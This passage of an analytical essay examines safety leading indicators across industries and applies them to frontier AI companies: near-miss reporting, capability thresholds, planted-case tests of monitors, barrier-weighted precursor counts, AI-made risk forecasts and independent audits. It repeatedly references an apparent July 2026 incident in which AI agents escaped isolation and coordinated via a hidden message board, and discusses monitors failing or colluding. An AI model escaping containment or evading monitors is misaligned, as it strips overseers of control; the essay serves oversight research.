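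The suit is a test of whether legal exposure discourages reporting. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all its known incidents and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Other companies will have a reason to report more if the state wins mainly because OpenAI withheld information, but their lawyers will advise them to write down less if it wins mainly by using what OpenAI disclosed. SB 53's confidentiality keeps reports from the public but doesn't stop the state from suing over the events they describe. California could borrow from NASA's reporting system for pilots and bar the use of a near-miss report against the company that filed it, while leaving the company liable for harm and for concealment.

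Even outside investigators feel pressure to keep companies willing to disclose. METR wrote that it knew its work might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR's admission is useful, but it also shows the weakness of an arrangement in which investigators need a company's goodwill to be invited back.

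A duty to report near misses can also discourage companies from looking for them, because a company that reads none of its transcripts will have none to report. The rule would therefore also need to require each company to state how many runs it had, what share it monitored and how it tested its monitors. Readers could then take into account that a count of zero is much weaker evidence when a company monitors 2% of its runs than when it monitors 95%.

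The remaining objection is that near-miss counts are noisy, because agents try forbidden things all the time and most attempts come to nothing. If companies had to report every attempt, the few serious events would be hard to find. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gets past a barrier meant to contain it, even if no harm follows, and count linked actions by many agents as one event. Under that rule, OpenAI would have filed about six reports between late May and 19 July on the events it has described. The 80-plus losses of control it allegedly reported to California would produce many more, but no more than the 100 to 200 reports a year that a laboratory already screens for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

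## What the cases share, and how an indicator can be tested

Of the nine cases, only the airlines had enough disasters to compare a measure with a series of them, and even there chance could explain the differences between companies. In the other cases, researchers compared the measure with a lesser event, a single disaster or nothing. The table uses Hopkins's distinction between safety activity, failures found by testing and failures in use.

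| Case | Hazard pathway | What people counted | Type of measure | Test of the measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City refinery | Overfilled tower, vapour cloud, explosion | Injuries; also leaks | Failures in use, but injuries concern a different hazard | A look back after one explosion | Injury rate was at a record low; leaks rose but didn't point to the tower |
| US refining standard | Many routes to a fire, explosion or toxic release | Releases, fires and injuries; each site's own lower-tier measures | All three kinds | No published test of whether lower tiers predict upper ones | Too few events to judge one site |
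| Norwegian platforms | Ten kinds of precursor, such as leaks and well incidents | Weighted near misses, barrier tests, survey answers | Failures in use, failures found by testing, opinions | Survey scores against leaks | Modest link with leaks; no major accidents to compare |
| Airlines | Several, such as runway collisions and loss of control | Incidents and nonfatal accidents | Failures in use | Event rates against passenger deaths | No reliable link |
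| US reactors | Loss of cooling, then core damage | Colour-coded indicators; scored near-accidents | Failures in use and by testing, some weighted by a risk model | Sum of scores against one core-damage accident; a look back at Davis-Besse | Scores were plausible; indicators missed the corroded lid |
| AI and biological weapons | A model's advice, a novice's laboratory work, a weapon | Scores on biology tests | Test of the hazard, not of a barrier | Randomised laboratory trial | High scores, but no significant benefit on the core tasks |
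| Rare misbehaviour by AI models | One dangerous answer among billions | Bad answers before release | Failures found by testing | Forecasts against later rates | Useful for common misbehaviour, untested for the rarest |
| Cheating by AI models | Rule-breaking that spreads to sabotage | Cheating in test tasks | Failures found by testing | Training experiments | Mixed evidence of a shared cause |
| July 2026 break-in | Agents escape isolation and cause mass harm | Incidents | Failures in use | None | Counts rose when companies searched harder |

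In several of these cases, someone had good evidence before the harm occurred. BP's computers had stored the tower's level readings, the FAA had tracking data on the helicopters near Washington, and OpenAI's staff had found the agents' message board. Each record concerned one hazard in one place. Company-wide and national totals were much less useful because they mixed hazards and sites, and because they changed with how hard people looked for problems and what they earned for good figures.

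The cases differ most in how well anyone understands the path to disaster. Engineers know enough about how a reactor core overheats to map the sequence of failures and give each failure a rough probability, so they can say that one near-accident was a hundred times as dangerous as another. Nobody can yet do this for AI agents that escape control, so an auditor can count such incidents but has no sound way to weight them.

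They also differ in how fast the system changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's precursor records cover more than 50 years, during which the same types of reactor stayed in service. A refinery needs decades of data to show that its rate of serious releases has halved, but it will probably still be there by then. AI companies release new models every few months. By the time researchers have validated an indicator on one model, the company may have replaced that model with another to which the result doesn't apply.

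### What the reviews found

*Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest search for evidence and covers every industry. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, funded it. The review found 48 studies published since 2010 that compared leading indicators with safety outcomes. In 27 of them, at least some of the indicators were associated with better outcomes. Another 20 had unclear results, and one found no effect.

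These studies are weak evidence. None was a controlled experiment, and the reviewers judged 41 of the 48 (85%) to be at moderate or high risk of bias. All 15 studies of a new guideline, tool or process reported an improvement, but only three reported whether it was statistically significant. Companies often introduce a new process after a bad year, and a better year usually follows whether or not the process works.

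Almost every study reported some favourable result, which is a further reason for doubt. Small studies should miss even a real effect fairly often, so disappointing results have probably gone unpublished. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues say they may have missed unpublished company data showing benefits, but they seem more likely to have missed unpublished data showing none.

Most of this evidence also concerns harms other than rare catastrophes. Injuries were the most common outcome, used in 25 studies, and construction was the most common industry. A more recent review, *A state-of-the-art review of safety leading indicators across diverse industries* (2025), also focuses on occupational safety.

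Norway's offshore regulator had already asked for a review focused on major accidents. Kilskar, Øien and colleagues presented the results at an oil industry conference in *Major Accident Indicators in High Risk Industries* (2016). They reviewed 174 documents, most of them published after Texas City had made process safety indicators popular. According to JPT's summary, *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, they found no documented relationship between indicators and the risk of a major accident, and no proven effect of using indicators.

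Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, reached a similar conclusion from theories of accidents. If a leading indicator tracks the steps before a loss of control and a lagging indicator the steps after it, the two ought to be connected, because the steps belong to the same accident. They wrote that nobody had demonstrated this connection. They also found that most theories explain past accidents but offer few starting points for measuring the risk of the next one. In their view, most published indicators are not "solid" enough.

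The lack of evidence these reviews found doesn't show that indicators don't work, because with so few disasters to study, researchers would have trouble documenting even a strong relationship.

### Watching the assumptions

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the search for general indicators has failed because there may not be any. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes monitoring the assumptions that a particular system's safety rests on. A leading indicator, by this definition, is a sign that one of those assumptions is false or becoming doubtful. (BP partly funded the research.)

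The midair collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002 shows what such an indicator might look like. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey it even if an air traffic controller told them to do the opposite. Air traffic control was also designed on the assumption that two controllers would be on duty. Both assumptions had been false for some time before the accident, the first at one airline and the second on night shifts at one control centre. Someone could have discovered this from the airline's training syllabus and the control centre's staff rota.

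Analysts find the assumptions by starting with the hazards and working out what must stay true for each one to remain under control. They look beyond broken equipment, since an accident can also happen when every part works but people and machines give conflicting instructions. For each indicator, they write down the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what that person must do if it is false. Agreeing on the action beforehand makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result.

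Leveson would have analysts identify the assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's life, then rank them by how severe the consequences would be. She would not rank them by how likely they are to fail, because such estimates are often badly wrong. Boeing, for example, assumed that a battery on its 787 airliner would have a particular type of failure once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

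To the objection that almost anything could plausibly fail, so the list may never end, Leveson responds that an analysis of a new safety authority at NASA identified only 250 risks, most of which didn't need continual monitoring. By comparison, NASA was collecting 600 figures a month on the Space Shuttle before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss. But ignoring likelihood discards useful information where a decent risk model exists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed a probability for each link in the chain of events to show how much the corroded lid at Davis-Besse increased the risk from the clogged sump.

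There is little direct evidence that the approach works. In the most concrete trial, researchers applied a version of it to a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to adopt. This shows that the method produces warning signs that practitioners like, but not that using them prevents accidents.

Checking assumptions still has an advantage over a general index, because the case for it doesn't depend on a statistical correlation. An auditor who had checked the nuclear industry's assumption about leak detection would have found a weakness worth fixing, whether or not the lid at Davis-Besse ever burst. The method helps less with assumptions that nobody realises they are making.

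### Predicting the next event down the chain

If disasters are too rare to predict, a researcher can test whether an indicator predicts something closer to a disaster, such as a death. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) did this in *Lagging or leading?*, using data from 24,910 American mines over 12 years. They tested whether a mine's injuries and near misses in one year predicted deaths there the next, allowing for the hours worked. The near misses included fires, roof falls and hoist failures.

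Each additional near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event in the following year, so ten more would be associated with 34% higher odds (1.03^10 = 1.34). Injuries also predicted fatal events, except for permanently disabling injuries, which had no significant relationship with them.

With 413 fatal events, the study provides far better evidence than a single refinery could. But its model did not adjust for the type of mine, even though the sample ranged from coal mines to gravel pits. If coal mines have more roof falls and more deaths year after year, near misses would predict deaths without showing that any particular mine had become more dangerous. Most of the fatal events killed only one person, so the study is better evidence about ordinary fatal accidents than about disasters.

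Near-miss reports rose by 67% in the year after a fatal event. Mines may have become more dangerous, but it is at least as likely that people reported more because of the death. An auditor could not tell which from the rise alone.

Predicting the next event leaves a gap in the chain. Suppose survey scores predict leaks and leaks predict explosions. It is tempting to conclude that survey scores predict explosions, but this doesn't follow. If the correlation between A and B is r, and between B and C is s, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

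rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r and s both 0.5, that is 0.25 ± 0.75, or from −0.5 to 1. Better survey scores could go with fewer leaks, and fewer leaks with fewer explosions, even though better scores went with more explosions. This might happen if well-run companies operated the most hazardous plants. The sign of the correlation between scores and explosions is certain only if r² + s² is greater than 1. If r and s are equal, each must be more than about 0.7, and few safety surveys have correlations close to that.

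A successful indicator can also fail this test. Suppose a survey correctly picks out 20 plants with a 10% chance of a serious leak next year, twice the chance at other plants. If managers then make repairs that cut the risk to 4%, those plants will be less likely to leak than the rest. A researcher who didn't know about the repairs could conclude that the survey was worthless or misleading. Any test of an indicator already in use therefore needs a record of what people did in response to its warnings.

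### Pooling sites

Combining data from many sites gives researchers a larger number of serious accidents to study. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) matched injury records with reports of chemical accidents at the same American facilities from 1996 to 2000, to test whether facilities with good everyday safety also had fewer major accidents. Many managers believed they did and others disagreed, but neither group had much data.

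The matched data covered 1,086 facilities. Of these, 53 had a major accident, meaning one that involved a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. Those 53 averaged 2.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year, while the others averaged 3.5.

The kind of work at each facility explained this. Poultry plants injure many workers but hold relatively small quantities of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants injure fewer workers but hold more of these chemicals. When Elliott and colleagues adjusted for the amount and danger of the chemicals on site, no significant relationship remained in either direction. This supports Hopkins's argument that injury rates don't measure process safety. But 53 facilities with major accidents are too few to rule out a modest link, and there was a hint that facilities with very high injury rates had more chemical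 accidents that hurt people.

Pooling sites can mislead when they differ in something that affects both the indicator and the accidents. Researchers can adjust for a difference they have measured, as with chemical hazard here, but not for one they haven't thought of. Comparing sites also reveals little about changes at any one of them, as with the Norwegian surveys.

### Looking back at close calls

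An auditor can instead collect serious close calls and check what the indicator showed before each one. This is quick because the events have already happened. It is also easy to do badly, because some warning sign precedes almost every accident. Leveson accepts that these signs may be recognisable only in hindsight.

Suppose 18 of 20 plants that had a serious close call had a large maintenance backlog the year before, and so did 72 of 80 similar plants with no close call. The share is 90% in both groups, so the backlog provides no information about which plants were in danger, even though the first group alone would seem like strong evidence for it as a warning sign. Most accident investigations have no comparison group, because investigators study only the site where the accident happened.

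The auditor should choose the comparison plants before looking at their records, and the people who read the records shouldn't know which plants had a close call. These readers should use only documents written before the close call, since an investigation will turn up many faults that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Even a careful review of past records covers only hazards that have already produced a recognised close call.

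### Planting known faults

Planted faults test how well people or instruments detect trouble. An auditor might insert false sensor readings into a facility's data and count how many the staff report. If staff report 54 of 60, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 96%. The auditor should also count false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything would detect all 60.

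Planting faults is the only one of these tests in which the auditor knows the right answer in advance. It can also be repeated as the system changes, without waiting for real failures. But it only measures whether faults are detected, not whether they lead to disaster. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. At Texas City, the usual way of testing an alarm hid the damage to its float.

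### Changing the indicator

None of the methods so far shows whether improving an indicator would reduce the risk. A heart-drug trial is the classic warning that it may not. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, which is that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a lethal loss of rhythm.

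The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, which were the indicator, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

| Outcome after an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular rhythms | 43 | 16 |
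| Other deaths | 20 | 10 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) calls the difference in deaths highly significant. It amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms, the deaths they were meant to prevent. The investigators ended treatment with both drugs early.

Extra beats still helped doctors identify patients in danger, but CAST showed that suppressing them with these drugs didn't remove the danger. The trial didn't show that every treatment of irregular beats is harmful. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 paper, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to patients unlike those in the trial.

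This distinction helps settle a question that *Indicator blues*, a booklet from the Norwegian regulator Havtil, leaves open. Experts disagree over whether an indicator has to cause the risk it stands for or whether a strong correlation is enough. Correlation is enough for an auditor choosing which plants to visit, but not for a company that rewards managers for improving the figure, because managers may improve it in a way that leaves the risk unchanged or makes it worse.

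### Prentice's criteria

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogate endpoints. Its central idea, as Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, is that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four conditions researchers usually check.

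1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the real outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the real outcome.

The fourth condition, that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, is the most demanding. In CAST, the drugs met the second condition and earlier studies supported the third, but the drugs made the real outcome worse. They must have harmed patients by some route that the count of extra beats didn't capture, so the fourth condition failed.

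At a refinery, the treatment might be a bonus for fewer leaks, the surrogate would be the leak count, and the real outcome would be explosions. The fourth condition fails if the bonus also makes workers hide faults, because then two refineries with the same leak count would have different explosion risks if only one paid the bonus.

The standard is hard to meet even in medicine. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, since few treatments act by a single route. Meeting the standard also doesn't prove that a surrogate is valid. A study can find no significant remaining effect just because it is small. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, and that these can produce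 a "surrogate paradox" like the one in CAST.

Later methods therefore combine many trials. According to Weir and Taylor, researchers check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the real outcome. They can then estimate how much a new treatment must improve the surrogate before they should expect it to improve the outcome.

Nobody can do this for refinery explosions, because the first condition requires enough explosions to show that a safety programme prevents them. But a trial with serious releases as the outcome is feasible. Suppose a company with 60 large refineries, each averaging 1.5 serious releases a year, randomly chooses 30 for a programme that clears overdue inspections. If the programme halves releases, the company should expect about 45 a year at the other 30 and 22 or 23 at the chosen ones. The total of 67 or 68 is more than the 54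 or so needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few companies own 60 refineries, but several could run the trial together. None of the 48 studies that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues found was a trial of this kind. Such a trial would still not test the last link, from releases to explosions.

### A warning that is right once in 1,250 times

Even a well-validated indicator's warnings of a rare disaster will nearly always be wrong, if a warning is right only when the disaster happens. Suppose a disaster strikes once in 10,000 plant-years, and an indicator flags 80% of the plants that are about to have one and 10% of those that aren't.

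| In 10,000 plant-years | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No disaster | 999.9 | 8,999.1 |

The indicator raises 1,000.7 flags for every 0.8 disasters it catches, so about one flag in 1,250 is right. It is still informative, because a flagged plant is eight times as likely as average to have a disaster, and an unflagged plant has only a 1 in 45,000 chance. Confirming this accuracy is hard because disasters are so rare. About ten would occur in 100,000 plant-years, and if the indicator had flagged eight of them, the true share of disasters it flags could be anything from 44% to 97%.

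Whether to act on a flag depends on the cost of acting. Suppose the disaster would cost $2 billion and a thorough inspection would halve the plant's risk for the year. At a flagged plant, the inspection is worth $2 billion × 0.5 ÷ 1,250, or $800,000. At a plant without a flag, it is worth about $22,000. If the inspection costs $200,000, the company should inspect only the flagged plants. It shouldn't respond to a single flag with a $10 million shutdown that also halves the risk.

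A company can move from cheap checks to expensive ones. If a second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about one in 157 plants that fail both will have a disaster. Among plants that also fail a third such check, about one in 20 will, and the shutdown is worth nearly $50 million. However, only 51% of the plants heading for a disaster would fail all three checks. Real checks are also seldom independent, since an old plant may do badly on all of them for the same harmless reason.

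Calling the other 1,249 flags wrong is also too harsh. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year is extremely dangerous, but in 99 years out of 100 a flag on it would count as a false alarm. A better test is to inspect some unflagged plants as well and compare the results. If inspectors find a serious fault at one flagged plant in five and at one unflagged plant in 50, the flags are directing inspectors to the right plants.

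## Measures that could track catastrophe risk at frontier AI companies

A hacking test can show that a new AI model is more capable than the last one, but whether it is more dangerous also depends on how well its developer can prevent theft and misuse. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, measure both their models' capabilities and their own protections against theft and misuse, and link the two measurements.

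A key risk indicator measures how dangerous an AI system or its surroundings have become, and a key control indicator measures how well a safeguard against that danger works. When a risk indicator crosses a threshold, the matching control indicator must reach a stated level. If the company can't reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

Both thresholds follow from a risk tolerance, the highest chance society will accept of a given harm. US aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance for AI and that companies should state their own until regulators do.

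Suppose the tolerated chance of a major cyberattack that uses the company's model is 1% a year, and the chance without safeguards would be 20%. The safeguards then have to remove 95% of the risk, since 20% × 0.05 = 1%. If a better model raises the chance without safeguards to 40%, they have to remove 97.5%. Given any two of the tolerated risk, the risk without safeguards, and the share of risk the safeguards must remove, an auditor can calculate the third.

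In an example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must be protected at level 3 on a scale of security against theft. Meeting this requirement is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The figures are fictional, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that establishing such links is still difficult. The example also covers only one route to harm. Protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to attack someone, so the same hacking score would require a second control threshold for misuse.

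### What twelve companies had put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares this scheme with the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will limit catastrophic risks. It scores each document on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

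| Part of the assessment | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied the best practice already in use on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That figure is probably a little too high, because taking the best of 12 subjective scores tends to pick out the generous ones. But companies could clearly improve a lot by adopting each other's practices.

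The indicators fall under risk analysis, the weakest part. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on its safeguards against misuse. None had promised, for example, that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) would succeed. A company could therefore find that 5% succeed and still release the model without breaking any numerical commitment.

Companies can also drop thresholds that become inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left them out of the final version, published in August 2025. This doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to them.

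A low score is good evidence that outsiders can't check a company's commitments, but weaker evidence that its models are dangerous, because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote rather than what they did. A threshold too high to catch anything would still earn credit. The researchers work for SaferAI, which developed the scheme they used and helped write the framework that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

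### Capability thresholds

Most companies' frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger stronger safeguards. These key risk indicators track what a model could help someone do, but not whether anyone is trying to do it or what would stop them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that other safety-critical industries define acceptable risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, while AI companies mostly use capability as a proxy.

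A test can easily understate a model's capability if testers use less computing power, poorer tools or fewer attempts than a determined user would. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt gives a score of 10%, but a user who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success.

A model's test score does not by itself measure the risk of harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes an attempt to link the two by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

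A fivefold increase could justify a threshold. But the figure is a judgement about something nobody has observed, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that practical help can lag far behind written test results. The figure would be much easier to trust if repeated trials showed that practical benefits grow with test scores.

Companies can game this measure by wording their thresholds vaguely. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or below for numerical risk thresholds, and phrases like "meaningful uplift" let a company decide after the test what counts. An auditor would need to see thresholds dated before training began and a record of every later change. The auditor would also need results from testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, with good tools and many attempts.

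### Counts of safety activity

A company can report how many evaluations it ran or what share of its training runs it monitored. These are type A measures in Hopkins's classification, so they are weak evidence about danger, but an auditor needs to know the share of runs monitored to interpret a count of incidents.

Coverage overstates how much of the risk is monitored when the unmonitored runs are more dangerous than the rest. Suppose a company monitors 950 of its 1,000 runs, and the other 50 are hacking tests with the safeguards off, each ten times as risky as an ordinary run. Coverage is 95%, but the unmonitored runs carry 34% of the risk (500 of 1,450 units, counting an ordinary run as one unit). OpenAI's monitoring had this kind of gap before the July 2026 break-in.

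A manager under pressure to raise the figure could split harmless jobs into many small monitored runs, or run more evaluations with less care. An auditor should therefore start from records of computing use rather than the safety team's list, because a run missing from the list still uses chips. The auditor could then pick some runs at random and check whether somebody reviewed their alerts.

The timing of evaluations also matters, because results from before a model gained new tools may no longer apply. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or below for committing to a regular schedule of evaluations. Only Anthropic got full marks, for tying its schedule to both elapsed time and growth in the computing power used for training.

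### Safeguards tested with planted cases

Auditors can measure how well a control works by planting fake cases, a measure the 12 frameworks lacked. Suppose an auditor plants 200 fake cases of misbehaviour by AI agents in a company's records, and the company's monitors catch 180, or 90%. Over the same period, the monitors also catch 18 real cases. If they catch real cases at the same rate, there were about 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 real cases, and the monitors missed about two.

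Even if the 90% catch rate is exactly right, chance makes 18 caught cases compatible with 18 to 24 real ones. The error is much larger if the planted cases are easier to spot than the real ones.

| Monitors' true catch rate for real cases | Estimated real cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as for planted cases | 20 | 2 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 |
| 30% | 60 | 42 |

The planted test can't show which row is right. To find out, the auditor could have reviewers read a random sample of records without seeing the monitors' alerts. This check uses real cases, so it doesn't depend on how well the auditor can invent fakes. Suppose the reviewers find 12 cases. Monitors with a 90% catch rate should have caught about 11. If the monitors caught only six, their catch rate is nearer 50% and the estimated total is 36. With 12 cases, though, the rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The estimated total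 will also be too low if reviewers and monitors overlook the same subtle misbehaviour.

Campos and colleagues suggest another control indicator, the number of jailbroken conversations per month. It is less useful because the count also falls when the company puts less effort into detecting jailbreaks.

Companies could raise their catch rate by training monitors on old planted cases, so the auditor should write new ones, plant them without notice and count false alarms. The test should also continue past the alert and measure how long staff take to stop the activity. When OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board, the discovery would have counted as a success in a catch rate, even though the hacking test went on.

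### Precursors weighted by the barriers left

Precursor events show what got past a company's barriers in practice, whereas planted cases test only the barriers someone thought to test. An auditor can give an event more weight when fewer barriers were left, which roughly approximates what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates for reactors. In the invented example below, an agent that reaches the internet with three barriers left counts for less than one that does so with a single barrier left.

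| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Events with three barriers left | 40 | 100 |
| Events with two barriers left | 5 | 5 |
| Events with one barrier left | 1 | 0 |
| Expected disasters if each barrier fails 1 time in 10 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Expected disasters if each barrier fails 1 time in 4 | 1.19 | 1.88 |

The number of events more than doubles. Whether the danger rises or falls depends on how reliable the barriers are. If they fail one time in four, there is only about a 5% chance of getting through both years without a disaster, so a clean record is some evidence against a failure rate that high. It can't show whether the barriers fail one time in 10 or one time in 20.

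The calculation also assumes that barriers fail independently. This is doubtful for AI agents, which can leave information for one another, and even more doubtful if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record, so nobody can yet estimate their failure rates as confidently as engineers can estimate a relief valve's.

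Public incident databases aren't enough to track near misses. They depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent events that attracted attention. Legal reporting duties are also too narrow to capture most near misses. An auditor would need access to transcripts, a list of barriers drawn up before the events, and the share of records the company searched. Where failure rates are guesses, the auditor should publish the number of events at each level instead of a single total. The easiest way for a company to lower the total is to argue that one more barrier would have held, so someone outside the team responsible should decide how many barriers were left.

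### Forecasts of catastrophe

A probability forecast estimates the risk of catastrophe directly. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard takes the median answer of four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs every week, and each model does its own web research and gives a short rationale.

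The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The institute had asked a panel of human experts a similar question in May and June.

| Horizon | AI models' median | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not reported |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' forecasts of the risk for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Assuming that AI would advance faster than expected over the next six months raised the forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

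The forecasts take little effort and can be made often, but it is almost impossible to check their validity against catastrophes. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, a forecaster who said 0.47% will have given that outcome a 99.5% chance, and one who said 5% will have given it a 95% chance, so the result would barely favour the first forecaster over the second.

The models' record on ordinary questions provides indirect evidence. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but chance could easily explain the margin. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but says we still need to learn how much the skill declines on other kinds. Conditional questions, such as how faster AI progress would change the risk, are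 one such kind.

Matching the best human forecasters may not be enough here. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) were among those who had underestimated AI progress most. A model that learned to forecast like them might share that error, and taking the median of four models doesn't remove an error they all share.

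The dashboard has two further weaknesses for an auditor. It covers the whole world, so it can't show which company is dangerous. The companies being audited also build the forecasting models, so if a low forecast ever became a condition for releasing a product, they would have a reason to train models that give low forecasts.

Forecasts would be more useful to an auditor if they covered events at a particular company that happen often enough to test the forecasts against, such as an agent getting past a containment barrier in the next six months. The auditor would need the exact question, all past forecasts, and the outcomes. A bad record on those questions would be a strong reason to ignore a forecast of mass death from the same forecasters, though a good record wouldn't validate one.

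### Who should do the checking

Most of these measures depend on information that only the company holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes giving independent experts secure access to it, including training processes, computing records and staff interviews. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

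The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues call this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors also get more confidential information and look more broadly at the organisation. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

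That gap affects some of the five kinds of measure more than others. At the lower levels, a company could hide training runs or near misses from an auditor, which would make its activity and precursor counts look better, but it would have more trouble faking the result of an unannounced test that the auditor designed. Until the higher levels become feasible, auditors should give more weight to tests they control.

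Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics and protect the criteria from gaming. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically when one stopped holding, which resembles Leveson's proposal that analysts monitor assumptions. Automatic expiry suits AI companies because an annual audit could be three models out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. They expect findings about a model to lose value fastest and findings about governance to last longest, which is a good reason to check the two on different schedules.

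Auditors' independence is harder to secure. None of the 12 companies in the 2025 assessment had promised in its framework not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and companies, and working urgently on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

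The eight proposed next steps would mostly build an auditing profession. They include accrediting auditors, creating a body to oversee them, funding independent checks of audit quality, and protecting good-faith researchers from legal action. Governments would clarify insurance cover for AI risks and require audits when they buy AI systems. Companies and funders would pay for research into the two higher levels and then test them. The oversight body is especially important because an auditor who depends on a few large clients has a strong incentive to be lenient.

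### Moving baselines and missing evidence

Better access won't solve every problem. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three types: questions without scientific consensus, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and methods that people agree on but don't carry out well.

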